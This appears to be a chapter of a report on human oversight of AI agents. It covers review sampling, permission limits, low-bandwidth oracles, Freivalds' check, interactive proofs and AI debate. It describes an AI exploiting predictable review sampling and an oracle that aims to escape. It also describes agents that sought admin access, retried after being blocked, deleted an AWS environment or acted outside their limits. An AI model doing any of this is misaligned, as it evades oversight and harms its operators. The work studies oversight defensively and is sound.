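Public software projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

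*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its open-source sample, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, the review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, although AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

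### Approving by habit

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of these requests. Users may be careless, or nearly all the requests may be harmless, and the rate alone can't show which. At that rate, though, each answer carries at most 0.37 bits of information on average. If a user approved everything, the answers would carry no information, and the agent would behave just as it would without asking.

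Some users stop approving an agent's actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, which found agents working more independently than before. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in, which may be a better use of limited attention if they notice what matters.

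People often miss problems that a machine usually flags for them, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Both groups could have read the gauges, so the students with the aid did worse because they checked them less.

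Relying on a machine may also make people worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, an overseer's capacity can shrink over the years even if their working hours stay the same.

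### Looking at a sample

An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample. If the reviewer looks at a share s of all actions and recognises a harmful one with probability q, the chance of catching at least one of n separate harmful actions is

1 − (1 − sq)ⁿ.

The following table gives the results for a reviewer who recognises every harmful action they see (q = 1):

| Share of actions reviewed | Harm happens once | Harm happens 10 times | Harm happens 100 times |
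|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is very good at finding faults that recur. A reviewer who reads 5 per cent of an agent's invoices will almost certainly find an error that affects 100 of them. Sampling is a poor defence against a harm that happens once, because the reviewer would have to read 95 per cent of the actions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Even when a harm recurs, a reviewer who reads 1 per cent of actions will miss 99 instances on average before catching one.

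The formula also shows when it is worth reading faster. A reviewer with a day to check 4,800 actions could spend ten minutes on each of 48 and recognise 90 per cent of the harmful ones among them, or one minute on each of 480 and recognise 20 per cent. The chance of catching a given harmful action is 0.9 per cent with careful reading and 2 per cent with skimming, so skimming is better. If the reviewer recognised only 5 per cent when skimming, the chance would be 0.5 per cent and careful reading would be better.

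An AI that knows a reviewer reads every hundredth action can misbehave on the other 99. If the reviewer instead samples actions at random after the AI has taken them, the AI can't know in advance which ones will be read. This helps only if the reviewer would recognise a harmful action on seeing it.

### Exceptions, delays and later review

Reporting only exceptions uses reviewers' time more efficiently, as in Anthropic's selection of about 50 cases a week. Reviewers then have to infer from the absence of an alert that nothing is wrong, and that inference is only as reliable as the system that raises the alerts. An overseer can guard against missed alerts by also reading a few random cases that the system did not flag. A fixed limit on reviews is also a problem, because if people can examine 50 cases and a bad week produces 60 serious ones, at least ten will go unread even if the system ranks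 cases perfectly.

Another remedy is to let agents act quickly when a mistake is easy to undo and make them wait for human approval when it is not. An agent might take 10,000 actions a day, of which only 20 are irreversible, such as deleting the last copy of a file or publishing a customer's data. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of those 20 can finish in five hours.

A delay gives reviewers more time but doesn't increase the number of cases they can handle in a day. At 15 minutes each, one person can review 32 requests in eight hours. If 40 arrive every day, the backlog grows by eight a day and reaches 240 after a month, so a new request waits more than a week. Reviewers under pressure will be tempted to approve requests without checking them properly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed, and the company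 kept up by routing work around human review.

Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Sending an email is easy to recognise as irreversible, but a small change to a payment system may become impossible to undo only after thousands of customers have relied on it.

People who review an agent's actions afterward don't have to keep pace with it, but they do have to review them while mistakes can still be fixed. If a bank can recall a mistaken payment for 60 days and an auditor checks the accounts every 90 days, payments from the first 30 days of each period can no longer be recalled by the time of the audit. Checking every month would solve this without requiring the auditor to read faster. If the harm is irreversible, such as a leak of medical records, a review can only help to prevent another.

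### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of trouble, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

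These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Writing ordinary software is not a listed high-risk use, so most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then.

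Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A person does not have to read every output, which leaves room for samples, alarms and delays. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum load per overseer, so a person can have every power the article lists without having time to use them.

Suppose a hiring system rejects 5,000 applicants and one recruiter has a 40-hour week to check its work. The recruiter could spend 29 seconds on each application, or choose 50 at random and spend over 45 minutes on each. If one in ten of the rejections were wrong, and the recruiter recognised every mistake in the sample, they would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 5,000 rejections were wrong, the chance of finding it would be 1 per cent.

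## Can limiting what an AI may do make up for the overseer's smaller variety?

The recruiter's work would be much easier if the hiring system could reject applicants only for lacking a legally required licence. Each rejection would rest on one fact, which the recruiter could check in a public register. Reducing the variety that reaches a regulator is called attenuation. It can make up for an overseer's smaller variety if it removes the disturbances the overseer can't deal with, and if the AI can't bypass the restriction.

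### Fewer disturbances, fewer responses

In Ashby's inequality, V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R), removing one bit of variety from the disturbances has the same effect as adding one bit to the responses. In the earlier example with 1,024 disturbances and four acceptable outcomes, the regulator needed at least 256 responses. If the disturbances come from an AI and its designers limit it to 64 of them, the minimum falls to 16.

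It matters which disturbances the designers remove. Suppose an overseer can handle only 512 of the 1,024 disturbances. Removing the other 512 would solve the problem, while removing the ones the overseer can already handle would also halve the variety but prevent no harm.

Ashby devoted a chapter of his 1956 book to small regulators that face very large systems, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump. He argued that these systems are usually hard to regulate because their disturbances are varied, not because the systems are large, though larger systems tend to have more varied disturbances. A regulator that is too weak can sometimes lower its standards or increase its capacity. If it can do neither, its "only hope" is to discover that the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to. Ashby called such a reduction in variety a constraint. For example, an AI's requests might differ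 in ten yes-or-no features, which suggests 1,024 kinds of request. If each of five features always matches one of the other five, there are only 32.

Repetition is another constraint. In one of Ashby's examples, a draught, some sunshine or a cold object may disturb a water-bath in any minute. Over 400 disturbances, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁹¹, and full regulation needs a matching sequence of responses for each. But a machine with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, can produce all of these response sequences. Similarly, three rules might be enough for an agent that processes 400 invoices, if each invoice can go wrong only in the same three ways as the others.

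The three rules work because the water-bath can deal with each disturbance separately. Ashby added that a good result over a whole year needs its own definition. Someone with three lottery tickets is happy if one of them wins, but someone tried three times for murder needs three acquittals. If any single mistake by an AI could be ruinous, its overseer, like the defendant, needs a good result every time.

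Ashby wrote about constraints that a regulator discovers. People can also impose constraints on an AI by restricting its actions, narrowing its interface or limiting its autonomy.

### A menu of sixteen items

Restricting an AI's actions removes rows from the table. An AI that answers customers in free text has a row for every text it could write. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, which is a variety of about 1,561 bits and far more text than anyone could read. If the company instead makes the AI choose from a menu of 16 actions, such as sending a tracking link or refunding a delivery charge, each choice has a variety of 4 bits, and a manager could think carefully about all 16 actions in an afternoon.

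An AI limited to a menu of 16 actions, or four bits of variety, can still do harm. If one item on the menu is "delete the customer's account", an AI that is trying to do damage can pick it every time. Removing that item would lower the variety by only 0.09 bits, but it would prevent all the deletions. The main benefit of a short menu is that people can check every item on it.

Overseers also need to consider sequences of permitted actions. An AI that chooses ten times from a menu of 16 actions can produce about a trillion different sequences, a variety of 40 bits. Some sequences are harmful even though each action is harmless on its own, such as refunding the same delivery charge a thousand times.

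### Narrow and standard interfaces

An AI that answers in free text chooses its wording, tone and emphasis as well as its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the risk that an AI built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true may, given a lot of freedom in phrasing, choose words that make its prediction come true. A form that accepts only a date or a number removes the choice of wording.

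Standard interfaces let an overseer handle many cases with one response. Suppose a company's AI handles invoices from 500 suppliers, each using its own layout. If the AI has to enter every invoice in the same form, with fields for the supplier, the order number and the amount, the company can use a single rule to check every amount against the original order. The rule won't catch a fraud that leaves those three fields correct, such as a change to the supplier's bank details.

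People sometimes limit what they accept because AI has already overwhelmed them. Chin and colleagues report that people can now use AI to mass-produce more low-quality scientific papers than existing moderators can handle. One open-access archive responded by considering computer science survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. This leaves the archive's moderators with less to judge, but it passes much of the work to peer reviewers.

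### Limits on time, money, permissions and scope

An AI with bounded autonomy may act alone only within set limits. A limit on the number of steps rules out long sequences without review. If an agent makes 50 choices from the 16-item menu before anyone looks, its sequence of choices has a variety of 200 bits. If it has to stop for review after every five choices, each sequence the reviewer checks has a variety of 20 bits.

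Limits on permissions and scope remove whole groups of actions. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't corrupt the records, though it might still leak them. A spending limit, such as the £1,000 cap on an AI's bank account in an earlier example, instead restricts how bad an outcome can be.

Limiting how often an AI may act protects overseers from having to handle too many small disturbances at once. Chin and colleagues point out that a company may be able to deal with one freedom-of-information request but not with 1,000 at once. If AI agents send the requests, a daily limit on each agent would help only if someone also limited the number of agents. Spending limits also require a cap on the number of agents, since 1,000 agents with £1,000 each can lose £1 million.

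None of these limits prevents every kind of harm. A time limit does little to prevent harm that takes one step, and a spending limit doesn't prevent harm that costs the agent no money, such as publishing a password.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle is probably the clearest example of a design that relies on attenuation. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its goal is to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. If the oracle could give any answer, it would give one that leads to its release.

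Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore let the oracle, however intelligent it is, choose only from a list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter messages.

The oracle also needs a reason to give a useful answer. In one example, the list contains the names of N companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is

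(N − rank) / (N − 1),

so it gets 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. With 32 companies, its answer contains 5 bits.

The design assumes, among other things, that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. A 5-bit limit gives no protection if the oracle can also send emails. The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

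Using several oracles can bring this problem back. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle can send only 32 messages, all considered safe, but the two together can produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody has shown that all of those are safe. If people can't check the first half without the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only for questions that people can split into parts and check one at a time.

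A short answer can also change the thing it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a simulation in which predictions about companies influenced investors and customers. A company's actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. For its published prediction to be accurate, the oracle would have to predict 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5. They say that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where its answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

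The simulation was built to test a different design, the counterfactual oracle, which doesn't limit the length of answers. Occasionally, this oracle's answer is hidden from everyone while an automatic system waits to see what happens and then scores the answer. The oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it has nothing to gain from influencing a reader. This design changes what the AI has reason to do without changing its variety.

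The short answers that make the low-bandwidth oracle safe also make it less useful. With 5 bits, it can choose among 32 existing drugs, but it can't describe a new one or explain its choice. People have to list every possible answer before they ask the question. They also need a way to score the oracle's choice, which can be expensive. When the question is which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

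The list is safe only in the sense that no answer on it should lead to the oracle's escape. Even a one-bit answer could get people killed if, for example, engineers ask whether a bridge can carry a heavy lorry and the oracle wrongly answers "yes".

### What the AI can do and what it will do

A system's effective variety can be smaller than its intrinsic variety, which is Chin and colleagues' term for everything it can do. For example, a heating system has less effective variety than intrinsic variety if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

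People can limit an AI's intrinsic variety or its effective variety. If a company takes away an agent's password for the payment system, the agent's intrinsic variety falls. If the company instead leaves the agent the password but tells it not to make payments, only its effective variety falls, and only if the agent complies. An agent that complies behaves just like one without the password, but an overseer who isn't sure it will comply still has to be ready for improper payments.

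Either kind of limit can make the AI less useful, because it involves the same trade-off between variety and alignment that the delivery company faces with its drivers. Too many rules can also defeat their own purpose. Chin and colleagues cite knowledge workers, who may need considerable freedom to find the best solution to a complex problem. Managers who restrict them unnecessarily may lose control of the larger goal.

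When people restrict an AI's responses, the problems it can no longer solve still need solving. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 customer requests a day, and its menu of 16 responses covers 900 of them. The other 100 go to staff. If each takes ten minutes, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day, enough for about two people. This may be worthwhile if those are the requests where a mistake would be expensive. But the company will notice the two salaries every month, and may never know what mistakes the restriction prevented.

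### The pressure to widen permissions

Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give AI agents more freedom, and demand for agents is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Agents are also working for longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests it came partly from users giving the agent more freedom. Anthropic concludes that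 its models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If customers agree, they will see existing limits as an avoidable loss of useful work.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. A person appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest ones. These figures are uncertain because an AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers had built around their agents.

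Users also remove limits because they find them annoying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automated check for most individual and team customers. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky. Among business customers, users of the check produced about 25 per cent more pull requests than other users, though part of the difference may be because they were already more productive. A company that saw such a figure would still find it hard to go back to requiring permission for every action.

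The old permission requests may not have limited the AI much anyway. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while the automated check blocked the same commands 89 per cent of the time. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is large enough that a company should hesitate to rely on a busy user's approval as a limit.

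### Declared limits and real ones

What people believe an AI can't do (its declared limit) can differ from what it actually can't do (its real limit) because of a badly chosen permission. Claude Code's users can write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. It found that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A rule that allows only Python looks narrow, but a Python program can delete files, copy data and start other programs.

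The names of permissions can also be misleading. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role that would have granted full administrative control, but the automated check stopped it. Without the check, that person might have continued to believe the access was read-only.

Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote an entire environment at Amazon Web Services, which provides computing services to other companies, and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. People thought they had limited what the agent could do, but someone had inadvertently given it the authority to make these changes.

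A real limit may also be only partly effective. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. It may find a safer method, but a harmful plan also gets more than one chance to succeed. If the check had an independent 89 per cent chance of stopping each harmful attempt, at least one of three attempts would get past it about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic partly addresses this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The actual risk could be higher or lower, because an agent that learns from one block may choose its next attempt better, and an agent with no harmful aim may stop trying.

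In 2026, several AI developers reported that agents they were testing had acted outside their intended limits. An overseer can therefore count a limit as reducing the AI's variety only if the AI stays within it, even when it has a reason not to.

Relying on a boundary that fails can be worse than having no boundary. A company might employ ten people to watch an unrestricted agent. If it restricts the agent to 16 actions, it can reasonably reduce the team to one person, because the law now requires fewer responses. But if the agent gets past the restriction, that person faces the variety that used to occupy ten people. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a protection that still works when the restriction fails, such as a backup on a disconnected disk. The backup depends on a boundary too, but checking that a disk is unplugged is much easier than checking that a long list of permissions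 has no mistakes.

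## Can a weak checker hold a stronger system to correct answers?

A weak checker can often reject wrong answers from a much stronger system, as long as people can say precisely what a right answer is and rejecting an answer does no harm. However, the checker can't force the system to give a right answer. Checking still helps a company that doubts the boundaries around its AI, because a good check on an answer works whatever kind of system produced it.

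### Checking a product without redoing it

Some tasks take much less computation to check than to do. One is multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method combines every row of the first matrix with every column of the second. If both are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion.

Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, A and B, and gives C as their product. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without multiplying A by B. The checker tosses 1,000 coins to make a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. Each of the three grid-by-list products takes a million multiplications, so one check takes about 3 million. If C is right, the two lists always match. If C is wrong,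 they differ at least half the time.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), the checker gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from C, and rejects the answer. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the checker misses the error, which it would catch with two of the four possible lists.

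The chance of catching a wrong answer is always at least half. If C is wrong, the grid of errors, AB − C, has at least one entry that isn't zero. If the checker tosses the coin for that entry's column last, that coin decides whether the entry counts towards its row's total. The two possible totals differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the checker can miss the error only if the last coin makes the total zero.

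Twenty checks, each using new random coin flips, take about 60 million multiplications, or 6 per cent of a billion. The probability that a wrong answer passes all of them is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

Checking may not always have such a large advantage. Faster methods than the schoolbook one exist for very large grids, and The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* lists a further improvement among results that OpenAI released in October 2026. If that unverified result is correct, the work of multiplying n-by-n grids can grow only about as fast as n^2.25, while the work of Freivalds' check grows as n². Ignoring constant factors, multiplying grids with a million rows would then take about 32 times as much work as one check, compared with a million times as much using the schoolbook method. Nobody has proved that the gap can't close completely.

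### Questioning an unlimited prover

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The main theorem about these proofs is IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of questions are the same. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle in this way in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on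 a board of any size. A verifier that could not work out the answer alone can therefore still check it if a sufficiently powerful prover helps.

The proof builds on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, which is far too many for the verifier to add up. Three variables are enough to show how a round works. Take the formula

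g(x, y, z) = x + 2xy + 3yz.

Its eight values add up to 14, but the prover claims that they add up to 15. Both parties work modulo the prime number 101, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The first round has three steps:

1. The verifier asks for the total over y and z, with x left as an unknown. The honest answer is 8x + 3.
2. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1 in the prover's answer, and checks that the two values add up to the claimed total. The honest answer gives 3 + 11 = 14, which would expose the false claim. The prover therefore sends something else, such as 9x + 3, which gives 3 + 12 = 15.
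3. The verifier picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 10. According to the prover's answer, the total over y and z is now 93. The true total is 83.

The prover must now defend a new false claim about a formula with two unknowns instead of three. The prover avoids this only if the verifier happens to pick a value of x where the false line meets the true one. Two different lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101. After two more rounds no unknowns remain, and the verifier can calculate g once and compare the result with the prover's final claim.

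Over the three rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 3 in 101. If the parties use a prime near a billion, the chance for a similar formula with 100 variables is about 1 in 10 million, and the verifier checks a sum of 10³⁰ terms in 100 short rounds. Adi Shamir completed the proof of IP = PSPACE by showing how to turn every question in PSPACE into claims that a verifier can check with this technique.

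### Two responses and a random question

These results are consistent with Ashby's law. If each of the million entries in C is a 64-bit number, the computer has 2 to the power of 64 million possible answers, and all but one are wrong. The checker has two responses, accept and reject. That would be far too few in a table without repeats, but the checker only has to prevent one outcome, accepting a false claim, and rejecting prevents it in every row. Like the overseer who can only stop or allow an action, the checker needs just two responses, provided it can tell which to use.

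The checker can use a random r to test whether C is correct with little computation. If the computer could predict that r would be (1, 1), it could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from the next entry in the same row, and the check would never detect the change. The checker must therefore choose r after it receives C.

Freivalds' check misses different wrong answers with each toss of the coins, whereas a fixed check always misses the same ones. The bound of one in a million therefore holds for every wrong answer, even one chosen by an adversary that is far more intelligent than the checker and knows the method perfectly. This is a much stronger guarantee than an average success rate on past cases.

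An Ashby regulator gains nothing by picking its responses at random, but Freivalds' checker picks only its question at random and always rejects when the lists differ. Without randomness, a verifier would gain nothing by asking questions, because the prover could predict the whole conversation and send it as one document. Interactive proofs would then cover only NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe NP is smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

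### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can get a similar guarantee without randomness by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check works the same way whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote the proof, and however long the proof is. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, but they don't have to follow the argument.

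On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a machine-checked version in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

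Unformalised results still need expert readers, who are few. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the unformalised majority.

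An AI's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its answers. Earlier in 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tested AI systems, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI's own attempt did better, but the company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without experts.

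Putting a proof into Lean also takes work, though an AI can do much of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If those figures are right, formalising and verifying the proof took about a fifth as long as finding it.

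The same proof shows that people still need to check whether a machine-checked proof matches the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but a reader who trusted the paper because of its Lean certificate would have been trusting an argument Lean hadn't checked.

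People may also accept a proof and learn little from it. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript but struggled to gain any understanding from it. That is a serious disappointment for mathematics, but an overseer who only needs to know whether a claim is true benefits from a check that doesn't require understanding.

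### Debate

Most questions people ask an AI, such as whether a business plan is sound or a medical summary is misleading, can't be stated formally in Lean. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about such questions in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. They intended developers to train the systems on this game, with honest and useful argument as the way to win.

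Debate can save the judge work. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims to know the total of 1,048,576 invoices, and another AI, Bob, says she is wrong. Alice must state the totals of the first and second halves. If her grand total is false, at least one of these must be false too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge can read. If Bob is wrong to object, he ends up disputing a correct invoice and loses.

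Irving and colleagues showed that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE, while a judge who reads one side's argument can handle only NP. Interactive proofs also reach PSPACE, with only one prover. But the proof of IP = PSPACE rewrites each step of a computation as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. Debate can avoid this problem by treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

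Debate depends mainly on two assumptions: the judge answers the last small question correctly, and the honest debater can find the opponent's mistake. Bob can find a false invoice total by adding up a million numbers. But if the argument is about every way a long game could go, he may have to search more positions than any computer can examine. The 2018 result allows such a search because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

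*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for some tasks. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. However, the honest debater must be able to set out the whole computation in a manageable number of steps, using human judgement only where a person can give it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for the same kind of human-assisted computation with one prover instead of two debaters.

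### Arguments that hide their flaw

When an argument is too difficult to set out in full, Alice can break it into smaller claims and let Bob challenge one. But this allows a trick that researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which Alice constructs an argument with exactly one false step that neither she nor Bob can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the divisors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. If he has to name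 the false claim, he can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

In this example Bob could show the judge his fast test instead, but other false arguments may have no such short rebuttal. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because Bob could then defeat every long argument, including the true ones.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true and no longer has to name the false one. With 1,000 ranges and one hidden divisor, he can give every claim a probability of 99.9 per cent. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, and her ignorance no longer helps her.

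The guarantee holds only under a stability assumption, which is roughly that the answer to the main question must not depend on very small changes in these probabilities. A true argument can violate this assumption if its conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 steps, because a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each step can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Alice would then have to find an argument that is less sensitive to small doubts, and for some true claims there may not be one.

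### How well do judges do?

The theory assumes that the judge answers small questions correctly, so experiments have to test whether real judges do. The first results were encouraging but came from artificial settings. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and had two agents compete over which pixels of a handwritten digit it saw. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

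*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the mixed results of experiments between 2022 and 2024. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but much less when the judge could see everything. This suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better judgement.

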